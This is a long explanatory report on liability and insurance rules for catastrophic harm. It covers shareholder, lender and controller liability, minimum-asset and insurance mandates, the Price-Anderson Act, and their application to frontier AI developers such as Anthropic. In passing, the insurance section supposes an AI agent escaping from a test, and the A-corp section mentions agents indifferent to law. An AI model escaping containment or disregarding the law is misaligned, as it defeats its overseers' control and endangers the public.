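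Schley calls limited liability a "phantom problem", because it is hard to find victims whom companies have failed to compensate. But settlements can hide a shortfall, and some shortfalls have been visible. By 1991, asbestos claims had bankrupted eleven major companies. One of them, Johns-Manville, put $1.7 billion into a trust for victims. The trust ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the rest were worth an estimated $6 billion.

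### Double liability

Double liability, the old rule for American bank shareholders, is a capped version of the same idea. Shareholders owed at most the face value of their shares on top of what they had invested. Many states also applied double or triple liability to ordinary companies in the nineteenth century. Because investors know the most they can lose, the rule is easier to accept than unlimited liability. Evidence from banks suggests that double liability encourages caution, at least in normal times.

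Double liability has a limited effect on care because it caps the owners' losses. If the plant's shares have a face value of $20 million, an explosion costs the owners up to $40 million. Skipping the tests gains them $1 million and adds an average of $0.8 million to their losses from explosions, so they still skip the tests. Triple liability would raise that added loss to $1.2 million, and they would run the tests.

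Face value would be a poor basis for the cap today because companies often set it at a fraction of a cent. A cap based on the market price would make shareholders liable for far more, especially in a valuable company, because the price includes the future profits that an accident may destroy. In effect, shareholders would have to replace much of this lost franchise value with their own money. Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. If its shareholders were liable for that amount and could all pay, the victims of a $5 trillion accident could collect about $1.34 trillion, including the company's $237 billion of cash. They would recover 27 cents on the dollar, compared with 5 cents from the cash alone.

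### Parent companies and the people in control

Courts can already make shareholders pay by disregarding the company form, but they rarely do. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies with two cabs each, and each cab carried only the minimum insurance the state required. New York's highest court would not make him pay merely because the companies were small and underinsured. Millon's *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability* argues that limited liability should not protect shareholders who use it to behave opportunistically towards third parties. Courts would then have to judge which arrangements are opportunistic, and owners could not be sure in advance how a court would decide.

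The threat of holding a parent company liable may have little effect if it is uncertain. In the earlier example, a company with assets of $90 million moved its plant into a subsidiary worth $20 million and stopped taking care. If the company expects courts to hold the parent liable after one accident in ten, its expected loss from an accident is 20 + 0.1 × 70 = $27 million, and it still takes no care. It would choose moderate care if it put the chance of parent liability above about one in seven, and high care only if it put the chance above roughly four in five.

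A law that always made parents pay would restore high care, and the rise in pollution after the *Bestfoods* ruling suggests that parents respond to such rules. But parents would also look for ways around the law. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that if it covered only wholly owned subsidiaries, a parent could sell 5 per cent of the shares to the public. If it covered majority owners, a parent could keep 49 per cent and still control the company. If it covered all corporate shareholders but no individuals, large firms could sell their dangerous plants to small listed companies. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore want a single rule for every shareholder.

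LoPucki would instead make the people who actually control a company liable for the harm it wrongfully causes, even if they own no shares. Victims could usually enforce this in one lawsuit, whereas he thinks proportional liability would require thousands. Whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act would be liable, so they could not escape liability by selling the company before the accident. The main difficulty would be proving who was in control, particularly if several people had divided the decisions.

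LoPucki's rule seems well suited to AI developers whose founders hold most of the votes, because it makes the people who control the company liable. But a founder with nearly all his wealth in the company would lose most of it in a disaster even without the rule. The rule puts only his other assets at additional risk, and these may be small compared with the harm, especially if he gives some away.

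### Victims before lenders

A milder reform would pay accident victims before secured lenders. In the earlier bankruptcy, the firm had $50 million of property, and its bank took $30 million before the victims received anything. If the victims came first, they would collect the whole $50 million, and the bank would lose its loan. Owners could no longer shield their money from victims by borrowing against the plant.

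The bank would charge more, inspect the plant or insist on insurance. A firm could escape the rule by leasing equipment instead of buying it. Anthropic, for example, leases some of its chips. Lenders could also make short loans and refuse to renew them at the first sign of trouble.

Hansmann and Kraakman would pay victims after all lenders and suppliers, because under their proposal victims could collect any shortfall from shareholders. They argue that shareholders are usually better placed than small suppliers to judge and spread the risk of accidents. That argument fails if shareholders keep limited liability, and victims then have much more to gain from being paid first.

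### Lenders who owe damages

Under a priority rule, a bank can lose only its loan, but lender liability makes it pay damages out of its own money. The Superfund law on contaminated sites exposed some American lenders to this liability. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable if it had enough influence over a borrower to affect how the borrower handled waste. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* explains that such a lender might have to pay for the whole clean-up. Congress narrowed the rule in 1996, so that a lender generally owes nothing unless it takes part in managing the site. That protection may also discourage lenders from supervising safety.

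Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, shows that making lenders pay in full for accidents can make accidents more frequent, even if the aim is to have rich and experienced lenders supervise the firm. A lender that may owe damages demands a higher repayment if there is no accident. The owner then keeps less of the profit from a safe year, and so has less to lose from an accident.

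This example, with invented figures, shows how this happens. An owner borrows the whole $20 million cost of a plant, which will bring in $40 million if there is no accident. An accident would wipe out that income and do $100 million of harm. The chance of an accident is 10 per cent, or 5 per cent if the owner takes precautions that the lender can't observe and that cost her $0.9 million in effort. The lender sets the repayment to break even on average.

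| Lender owes after an accident | Repayment if there is no accident | Owner keeps if there is no accident | Value of precautions to owner | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1 | 18.9 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 15 | 21.8 | 18.2 | 0.91 | 5% |
| 100 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 0.33 | 10% |

The precautions reduce the owner's chance of losing her profit by five percentage points. That reduction is worth more to her than the precautions' $0.9 million cost if the lender owes nothing or $15 million, but not if the lender owes the full $100 million. Making the lender fully liable therefore leads her to skip the precautions, which doubles the accident rate. If the lender owes only $15 million, she still takes them, and the victims of an accident receive that amount.

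Pitchford finds that the most efficient of the rules he compares are partial lender liability and an equivalent requirement that owners put in some of their own money. In the example, an owner who had to supply $5 million of the cost would take the precautions even if the lender were fully liable. In a 2001 reply to comments on the article, Pitchford agrees that the perverse effect is weaker when lenders are wealthy and have more bargaining power. One reason is that a lender already charging as much as the borrower can pay can pass on little of the cost of liability.

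The result also depends on how much the lender knows about the firm. Marcel Boyer and Jean-Jacques Laffont (1997) found that full liability works well if the bank knows everything about the firm's activities. In the example, such a bank would make the loan conditional on the precautions, since $0.9 million of effort would save it $5 million in expected damages. When the bank knows less than the firm, they too favour partial liability. A lender to an AI developer would probably be in this weaker position, because even the developer's own staff may not know how dangerous a new model is.

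Lender liability can also weaken care by making a rescue after an accident more likely. *Environmental Risks* studies banks that cannot commit in advance to whether they will refinance a firm, and finds that they refinance more readily when they are liable. Owners who expect a rescue have less reason to fear that an accident will end their business. They stand to lose less of F, so they invest less in preventing accidents.

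### Paying for the protection

In *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, Simkovic (2018) compares limited liability to free insurance for shareholders. He thinks it does the most harm when a risk is new, because an industry often learns of a danger long before regulators do. Investors who understand the danger early can pay themselves dividends for years and leave the loss to the public. For example, many tobacco company scientists believed in the 1950s that smoking was harmful, but in 1999 the industry still publicly denied that there was proof.

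Simkovic proposes making firms pay for limited liability or give it up. Firms that privately considered their work dangerous would tend to pay, which would help regulators decide which firms to examine. A firm's choice would be less informative if its owners had little wealth, because they could accept unlimited liability without risking much. The choice would also reveal little about frontier AI developers, because there are few of them and all would probably pay.

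The public cost of limited liability is uncertain. LoPucki cites an estimate of 20 per cent of national output. Simkovic's range of 5 to 20 per cent covers all the known harm that economic activity does to outsiders, including pollution by firms that could easily pay for it, so the part due to limited liability is presumably smaller.

Verstein would make states bear the costs of the limited liability they grant. States now earn fees by creating companies, while victims elsewhere bear the losses. If states bore those costs, they would have a reason to limit the protection or charge more for it, though owners might then form their companies abroad.

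### Companies run by AI agents

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company to deal with harm by AI agents, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. It could act only by presenting a secure digital certificate, which would link each action to its human owners. This would help a victim who knows that one of thousands of interacting agents harmed her but can't tell whose it was.

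The A-corp would also hold the money and computing power that its agents need to pursue their goals. Paying damages would use up those resources, so Arbel and colleagues expect even agents that do not care about the law to avoid causing harm. The human owners could also be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. LoPucki thinks companies run by algorithms would mainly be useful for crime and has argued for banning them. Arbel and colleagues defend the A-corp as a way to trace and deter harmful agents. They would make it compulsory because they doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough.

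An A-corp would make it easier to find a defendant but would not ensure that the defendant could pay. An A-corp with $1 million can lose no more than $1 million, however much harm it does. If A-corps' owners had ordinary limited liability, a developer could put its riskiest agents into an A-corp with almost no money, much as some shipowners gave each tanker its own company. Arbel and colleagues also expect badly run A-corps to lose their resources and disappear. That might eliminate A-corps that cause frequent small losses, but one with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would probably prosper for decades.

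### When shareholders cannot pay either

Unlimited liability lets victims collect from the combined wealth of everyone the courts can reach, which is larger than the firm's assets alone. Suppose Anthropic causes a $5 trillion accident that destroys its business. Once it has paid out its $237 billion of cash, about $4.76 trillion is still owed. Its existing shares were worth $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day of trading, so at that price an investor would owe about $3,700 for each $1,000 of shares. An investor with $5,000 of them in a $100,000 portfolio would owe roughly $18,000, which she could probably pay.

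The founders could not pay their share. They own about a tenth of the company, so they would owe at least $476 billion after their shares had become worthless. Proportional liability would therefore add little to what they stand to lose in a disaster, although they control most of the votes. It would affect them mainly before a disaster, if worried investors pushed down the share price.

If a pandemic caused $16 trillion of harm, the same small investor would owe about $61,000 of her remaining $95,000, and the pandemic would probably have reduced the value of her other investments too. Many shareholders with larger stakes would be bankrupt. Once the harm exceeds everything the shareholders have, even unlimited liability gives them no reason to limit the damage.

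## Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

Holding shareholders or lenders liable works only if victims can still collect from them after an accident. A law can instead require a firm to show beforehand that it could pay damages, from its own assets or through insurance, as Texas did with its small oil producers. Some American states have similar rules for drivers, builders and firms that transport hazardous waste.

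Shavell (2005) compares the two methods in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. An asset requirement keeps poor firms out of a dangerous activity. An insurance requirement lets them in if they pay a premium, so its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the firms are.

### Keeping out firms with too little money

In the earlier care example, an accident causes $100 million of harm. A firm can spend nothing, $1.5 million or $3 million on care, and its chance of an accident is then 10, 5 or 3 per cent respectively. Under strict liability, a firm with assets of $20 million takes no care and opens any plant that earns more than $2 million, although each plant has an expected cost to society of $10 million.

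A law that requires firms to have assets of at least 30 would stop this firm from operating. Society gains from that if the plant would have earned between 2 and 10. But the law would also stop a plant that earns 12, which is worth having even if the firm takes no care. The state can't make an exception for such a plant because, in Shavell's model, it can observe a firm's assets but not its care or its gain from the activity.

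Shavell shows that some minimum asset requirement is worthwhile exactly when the average gain from the activity, among everyone who might take it up, is less than the expected harm without care, which is 10 here. People with no assets would all take up the activity and take no care, so excluding them benefits society on average only if this condition holds.

The best minimum in his model is always lower than the harm. For example, a firm with assets of 99 takes high care and opens any plant that earns more than 5.97, although the true cost is 6. A minimum that excluded this firm would prevent a loss of at most 0.03 per plant, but would give up the whole benefit of every plant that earns more than 6.

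The requirement doesn't make any firm more careful in this model, because firms that qualify behave as they would have without it. A real firm might raise money instead of leaving. If the owners of the firm with 20 put in another 55, they would have enough at stake to choose high care. Shavell accepts that this possibility justifies a higher minimum. A regulator would then have to check that the owners didn't take the money out again.

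An asset requirement would do little about the largest AI developers. A minimum of $100 billion would exclude every start-up but let Anthropic, with its $237 billion, carry on as before. No developer could meet a minimum close to the $5 trillion of harm in the earlier example.

### Buying cover for the whole harm

Suppose the law instead requires insurance for the full 100, and competing insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out. If insurers can see how much care a firm takes, they charge 10 for no care, 5 for moderate care and 3 for high care. Adding the cost of care brings the firm's total to 10, 6.5 or 6, the same as the cost to society. High care is therefore cheapest for every firm, however poor, so every firm takes it.

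If the insurer can't observe how much care the firm takes, the premium can't depend on it. The firm then gains nothing from taking precautions, because the insurer pays for the whole accident. The insurer expects this and charges a premium of 10 whatever the firm does.

| Assets | Insurance | Care taken | Opens plants that earn more than | Cost of each plant to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | None | 2 | 10 |
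| 20 | Full, care observed | High | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | Full, care unobserved | None | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | None | Moderate | 4 | 6.5 |
| 50 | Full, care observed | High | 6 | 6 |
| 50 | Full, care unobserved | None | 10 | 10 |

In the case of the firm with assets of 20, compulsory insurance is an improvement even if the insurer cannot observe how much care the firm takes. The firm took no care without insurance either, and once insured it opens only plants that are worth their full cost.

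Insurance that ignores care does some good and a lot of harm when the firm has assets of 50. The firm no longer opens plants that earn between 4 and 6.5, which society is better off without. But it also gives up plants that earn between 6.5 and 10, which were worth having, and runs the rest without care, which raises the cost of each to society by 3.5.

Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe care, but that either may be better if they can't. He also finds that both requirements tend to do harm where a firm's customers are the only victims, because customers who know the risk will already pay less for a dangerous product.

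### Buying cover for the shortfall

Most of the laws Shavell examined do not require a firm to insure the full required sum. The firm must show that its cover and the assets it has left after paying the premium add up to that sum. If the required sum is 100, the firm with assets of 50 buys cover of 52.6 for a premium of 2.6 and still has 47.4 of its own money at risk.

Moderate care then saves the firm 0.05 × 47.4 = 2.4 on average, which is more than its cost of 1.5. The firm therefore takes moderate care even if the insurer cannot observe it. Its expected cost of 6.5 equals the plant's expected cost to society, so it opens only plants that are worth having at that level of care. This is much better than the result with a full policy, because the firm still loses its own money in an accident, as it would under a policy with a very large deductible.

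The premium can still weaken care slightly, since a firm that has paid it has less left to lose in an accident. Without insurance, a firm with assets of 31 takes moderate care because this saves it 1.55. After paying a premium of 3.6, it has only 27.4 left to lose. The same care then saves it less than 1.4, so it no longer takes moderate care. Higher loan repayments had a similar effect in Pitchford's model of lenders who owe damages.

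Shavell uses this effect to show how an asset requirement can work better than an insurance requirement. In his example, some people have assets of 20 and others have 50, and spending 2.49 on care cuts the chance of a harm of 100 from 15 to 10 per cent. An asset minimum of 50 keeps out the poorer group, and the richer group takes care because doing so reduces their expected liability by 2.5, slightly more than it costs. An insurance requirement has to exceed about 87 to deter the poorer group, but the premium then leaves the richer group with less than 47 to lose, so they stop taking care.

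### When care limits the damage

Shavell's model concerns care that prevents accidents. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, change it so that the chance of an accident is fixed and care reduces the harm, as lifeboats do. Their results support much stricter requirements.

In the earlier containment example, a catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, and a $0.5 million system would cut its harm from $1,000 million to $100 million. Owners would buy the system only if their firm had at least $600 million, so a firm with $599 million is no more careful than one with nothing. Shavell's reason for admitting firms whose assets fall just short of the harm is that they behave almost perfectly, but that does not hold here.

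Kim and Koh show that the best policy may be to exclude every firm below the threshold. In the example, excluding them is best if the plants that earn at least $0.6 million earn, on average, less than the $1 million of harm expected from a plant without containment. The minimum would then be six times the harm that a careful firm could cause. A regulator who required only $100 million, reasoning that a contained accident does no more damage than that, would admit many firms that had not bought the containment system.

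Kim and Koh also find that society does at least as well when firms can use insurance to meet the minimum asset requirement, and that the regulator should usually set a higher requirement when they can. Part of this result depends on the unusual assumption that the insurer pays the whole insured sum after any accident, so owners who have limited the damage keep whatever part of the sum is not owed to victims.

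A normal liability policy pays only the damages. If it covers all of them, the owners have no reason to buy the containment system unless it lowers their premium. An insurer that can see the system would cut the premium from $1 million to $0.1 million, so the owners would spend $0.5 million on it. If the insurer can't see the system, the premium won't fall and the owners won't buy it.

### What insurers do besides setting prices

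In the care example, a fully insured firm pays 10 if its insurer can't observe how much care the firm takes, and 6 if the insurer can. Both would therefore gain from an annual inspection that cost less than 4, if they shared the saving.

According to Trout, insurers also make safety standards a condition of cover, leave part of each loss with the policyholder, advise on precautions, and refuse to pay if the policyholder broke the terms. They can refuse to insure a firm. Some insurers pay for research or lobby for stricter laws. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road-safety agency did, and insurers campaigned to make airbags compulsory.

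Some efforts by insurers to reduce risk seem to work. Trout cites an American study in which safer drivers were more likely to let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount, and monitoring then made those drivers 30 per cent safer still. But he also cites Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful.

Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has had little benefit and has sometimes made firms more careless, but insurance against rare and serious accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced them. One likely reason is that an insurer gains more from inspecting a client that could make a very large claim. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

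### How insurers fail to reduce harm

An insurer pays for its clients' liability, which may be much less than the harm they cause. It can therefore save money by making accidents harder to prove, for example by helping a client keep evidence of carelessness out of court. Trout considers this the worst way insurance can fail as regulation. He prefers strict liability partly because it leaves less to dispute in court.

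Insurance also does little to encourage care when victims seldom win compensation. Suppose victims in the care example recover their losses only one time in four. Even an insurer that can see exactly how much care the firm takes will charge 2.5 for no care, 1.25 for moderate care and 0.75 for high care. Including the cost of care, the firm pays 2.5, 2.75 or 3.75, so it takes no care. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a report for the state, warns that without liability, insurance probably won't make AI companies bear their costs.

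Competition between insurers has mixed effects on safety. An insurer that spends money on making its clients safer may lose them to a rival that didn't and that offers a lower premium. A monopoly insurer doesn't have this problem, but under a negligence rule it may have less interest in raising safety standards. This is because courts often judge a firm by what its industry normally does, so higher standards can make more of the insurer's clients liable.

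Insurers often price a new risk by selling small policies and using the claims to work out the right premium. They can't learn about catastrophes this way, so they tend to leave the market, as many did with terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001.

Insurers are usually limited companies too, so they can take the same kind of gamble as their clients. Suppose an insurer with $200 million sells $2 billion of cover against a catastrophe that has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year. Claims would average $2 million a year, but the insurer's owners can lose only the $200 million, so their expected loss is $0.2 million a year. They could sell the cover for $1 million a year and make a profit in nearly every year. Compulsory insurance therefore needs a regulator who checks that the insurer can pay.

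### Trout's proposal for frontier AI

Trout wants a law requiring the few frontier AI developers to insure against specific catastrophes. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could profit if more AI firms had to buy insurance, though he says it did not fund his research.

Under his proposal, each developer would need insurance of about $2 billion or more. The policy could not exclude disasters that insurers normally refuse to cover, such as attacks with biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a strong credit rating. A developer could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the group would still bear the loss and no outsider would examine the risk.

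He expects much less from a law requiring a wide range of AI businesses to buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for the routine risks, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait for claims data. The largest developers would use their captives, the insurance companies they own.

Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell the larger policies. After talking to some of them, Trout thinks a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He thinks the market would fail somewhere above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear power operators have done. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies cover them jointly at a higher price.

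The developers could afford this insurance. If the annual premium were 10 per cent of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

But $2 billion of insurance is also too little to change how much Anthropic's owners have at stake. If a precaution lowered the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save the insurer $2 million on average. If the catastrophe would wipe out the owners' entire stake in the company, the same precaution would save them $1.8 billion on average, 900 times as much.

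The better argument for the mandate is that an insurer might notice dangers that the owners neglect. Trout thinks the fastest developer is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risk, while insurers are used to thinking about rare disasters. A specialised insurer that could not exclude catastrophes from its cover would have to study how they might happen.

A mutual could also solve problems that developers can't solve separately. In an earlier example, each of five firms refused to pay $10 million for safety research that would save it $3 million. A mutual that insured all five would save $15 million in claims, so it would pay for the research. It could also require every member to take the same precaution, so none could get ahead of the others by skipping it. Developers outside the mutual, especially foreign ones, could still get ahead that way.

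Trout reports that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers regulating successfully involve mutual insurers, whose members have a reason to watch one another because they share the cost of claims. But the members also set the rules, and they might agree on lenient ones if all of them were in a hurry.

Trout wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, who founded the company Trout works for. They compare their idea to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. The comparison fits small AI failures better than catastrophes, because fires were common enough for insurers to learn which kinds of houses were more likely to burn.

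### Lessons from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which companies buy against hacking and data theft, is a closer comparison. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses it to argue that making developers liable may not be the most effective way to make AI safer. According to Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff's research finds that cyber insurers have reduced their clients' liability but increased the risk of harm, by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. Other firms then can't learn from what went wrong.

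In a May 2026 article for Tufts Now, Wolff explains why cyber insurers found it hard to judge their clients. They had little reliable data on past losses, and the threats kept changing. Assessing a client's security could require deep technical knowledge and intrusive access to its internal systems. She expects AI to be even harder, because the technology is more complex and changes faster.

An insurer without that access cannot base its premium on what the firm does, like the insurer that charges 10 regardless. Developers may be reluctant to grant access, particularly to an insurer that also covers their rivals.

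Cyber insurance has had some success in improving clients' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, so a stolen password alone is no longer enough to log in. Insurers can easily check whether a client uses multi-factor authentication, but they have no equally simple way to check whether a frontier model will stay within its limits.

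Wolff herself says that cyber insurers improved as they gathered more data, and that regulators became more active after hackers attacked a large American oil pipeline. She suggests that laws requiring companies to disclose AI risks and incidents could let insurers price a wider range of harms. Trout also wants the government to intervene, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much insurers could achieve with better information.

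In a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout leaves open whether outside checks on AI will reduce harm or turn into box-ticking.

### The insurance market in 2026

Insurers offer far less cover than Trout's mandate would require. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, says Munich Re sells cover for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said the biggest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody could supply it.

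OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that accounts of the amount differed. The full $300 million would pay for 0.006 per cent of a $5 trillion catastrophe.

OpenAI was also considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Its owners would then bear the full cost of any harm the company could afford to pay for, so they would still have a reason to be careful. Anthropic was already using some of its own money to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement.

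Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted by the National Law Review, that insurers may lack the expertise and the capacity to cover a catastrophe. It also says it may be unable to buy cover for some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all.

Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. By mid-year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests.

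These figures overstate how much cover has disappeared so far, because an insurer can file an exclusion without using it. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of exclusions as limited. Aon, an insurance broker, estimates that policies that don't mention AI cover more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks. A claim under such a policy may lead to a dispute over whether the insurer has to pay. Marsh, the largest broker, has told insurers that if they exclude AI, it will advise clients to go elsewhere.

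Policies written for AI have gaps too. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude systems whose workings the policyholder can't explain. An agent that escaped from a test could fall outside both kinds.

CSIS describes insurers as regulating AI by withdrawing from it, since many businesses won't do what they can't insure. Withdrawal probably restrains a hospital or a small software company much more than a leading developer with billions in cash. Under a mandate like Trout's, an insurer's refusal would also matter to the largest developers, because they could not legally operate without cover. Insurers would then have much the same power as a licensing authority. Trout does not want them to stop AI development this way, so he would have the government make sure that cover was available.

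Insurance that protects directors from personal liability could affect the people who run these companies more directly. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to pay if staff had already reported the safety problem internally. Directors would then have a strong reason to fix the problems they hear about, but they might also discourage staff from reporting problems in writing.

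## Pooling catastrophic losses across an industry

Insurers will not sell AI developers enough cover to pay for a catastrophe. American electricity companies had the same problem in the 1950s, when they wanted to build nuclear reactors. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what the industry could owe for an accident. The Act now makes every owner of a large reactor help pay for a serious accident at any of them. Several proposals for AI borrow from the Act.

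### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

The operator of a nuclear plant must buy the most liability insurance it can get on reasonable terms, currently $500 million for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. One pool of insurers sells all of it, and the average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site. If the damage exceeds $500 million, operators owe an equal share of the excess for every reactor in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor. If that is still too little, they may have to pay a surcharge of up to 5 per cent.

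| Source of money | Per reactor | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site of the accident | – | $0.5 billion |
| Charge on all 95 reactors | $158 million | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Most the industry can owe | | $16.3 billion |

Owners would pay the $15 billion only after an accident, and in instalments. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the yearly limit at $24.7 million per reactor, so the whole industry would pay about $2.3 billion a year for more than six years. Victims might get their money sooner, because under the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* the Commission can ask Congress for an advance or borrow from the Treasury, and repay it with interest from the later instalments. If an owner can't pay, the Commission covers its share and can arrange in advance to claim the plant's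 revenues and revoke its licence.

In exchange for the cap, owners take on all the liability for a nuclear accident, including any that would otherwise fall on their suppliers. They must also waive most of their legal defences after a severe release.

The industry owes nothing for damages above $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public fully and promptly, but the Act does not say where the money would come from. Once a court finds that damages may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to propose a compensation plan and must consider a wide range of funding sources, including taxes on the industry. Congress kept the right to tax reactor owners for this purpose, so the cap may protect them less than it seems to.

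No American accident has been expensive enough to draw on the upper layers. The most expensive, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million of the $140 million they had available. They paid living expenses to evacuated families almost at once. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar release from three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, because every owner would pay the industry charge three times.

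### What the cap is worth, and whether it is a subsidy

Suppose an accident at one reactor does $90 billion of harm. Insurers pay $0.5 billion, the reactor's owner pays $0.17 billion, and the owners of the other 94 reactors pay $15.6 billion. Victims or taxpayers bear the remaining $73.7 billion. If the reactor's owner is still worth $30 billion after losing the reactor, the cap on liability saves its shareholders almost all of that $30 billion.

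If such an accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, the cap is worth about $0.3 million a year to these shareholders, and the unpaid harm costs the public about $0.7 million a year. Both figures would be ten times larger if the chance were 1 in 10,000, and there have been too few severe accidents to tell which estimate is closer. The industry still says the limits are essential for building any new reactor. A benefit of $0.3 million a year seems too small to explain that position, so investors may think the danger is greater, or they may dislike a risk they can't measure. The industry also has an obvious reason to exaggerate how much it needs the limits.

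Taxpayers for Common Sense (2021) counts the Act among the major subsidies to nuclear power. Other critics add that it protects owners from the financial consequences of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the Act, at little cost to taxpayers, gives victims a secure source of money that ordinary lawsuits might provide much later or not at all. In its 2021 report to Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended only modest changes to the Act.

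Both sides can be right, because the Act affects rich and poor owners differently. A company that owned little besides one reactor would have almost nothing left after the accident, so the cap hardly protects it, while the industry charge gives its victims billions they could not otherwise have collected. The company with $30 billion left could lose all of it without the Act, but with the Act it pays $0.17 billion, the same as a blameless owner of one reactor. Liability then gives such a company little reason to be careful, so its care has to come from the wish to keep its reactor running, from government inspectors, and from the other owners.

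### How reactor owners watch one another

Owners have a reason to care about safety at each other's plants, because a company with ten reactors could owe about $1.7 billion for an accident at a plant it doesn't own. After Three Mile Island, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Companies that belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures plants against the cost of cleaning up their own sites, must also belong to INPO, as Trout explains in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024).

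INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but it can embarrass the people who run it. Trout cites a case from Joseph Rees's 1996 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, in which a utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of passing the warnings to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Rees and other observers consider the institute very effective.

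Shared liability may not be the main reason the system worked. Congress introduced the charge on every reactor in 1975, but the owners founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident four years later. The charge was then at most $5 million per reactor, which was perhaps too little to change the owners' behavior. The accident showed them that one company's mistake could turn the public and the regulators against them all. Trout, drawing on later work by Rees and Neil Gunningham, lists fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation among the reasons the system worked.

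Electricity companies could also share safety lessons without losing much, because few of them competed for the same customers. AI developers do compete, and a safety inspector would see research that their rivals badly want.

### Strict but capped liability for AI developers

In the 2024 paper, Trout proposes a similar bargain for the developers of the most advanced models. It would cover what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be strictly liable, so victims could not also sue the businesses that used the model. In return, the law would cap the developer's liability, though it would also require the developer to buy insurance.

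Trout defends the cap by arguing that insurers would charge prohibitive premiums for unlimited cover, and that a firm's wealth already limits what it can pay. He concludes that a cap set well above that wealth, backed by compulsory insurance, would leave victims better off than no cap. He also doubts that raising the cap far above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects they would only scale back their work.

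When Trout wrote this, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was worth $200 billion. By the end of 2026, Anthropic had more than $200 billion in cash, and its owners had about $1.8 trillion to lose. Suppose the company causes the $5 trillion catastrophe from the earlier examples and loses a fifth of its future profits as customers leave.

| Rule | Owners' average loss from the $5 trillion accident | Owners refuse a shortcut that adds 0.1 points of risk if it gains less than |
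|---|---|---|
| No cap, victims certain to win | $1,800 billion | $1.8 billion |
| No cap, victims win one time in four | $685 billion | $0.69 billion |
| $200 billion cap, victims certain to win | $513 billion | $0.51 billion |

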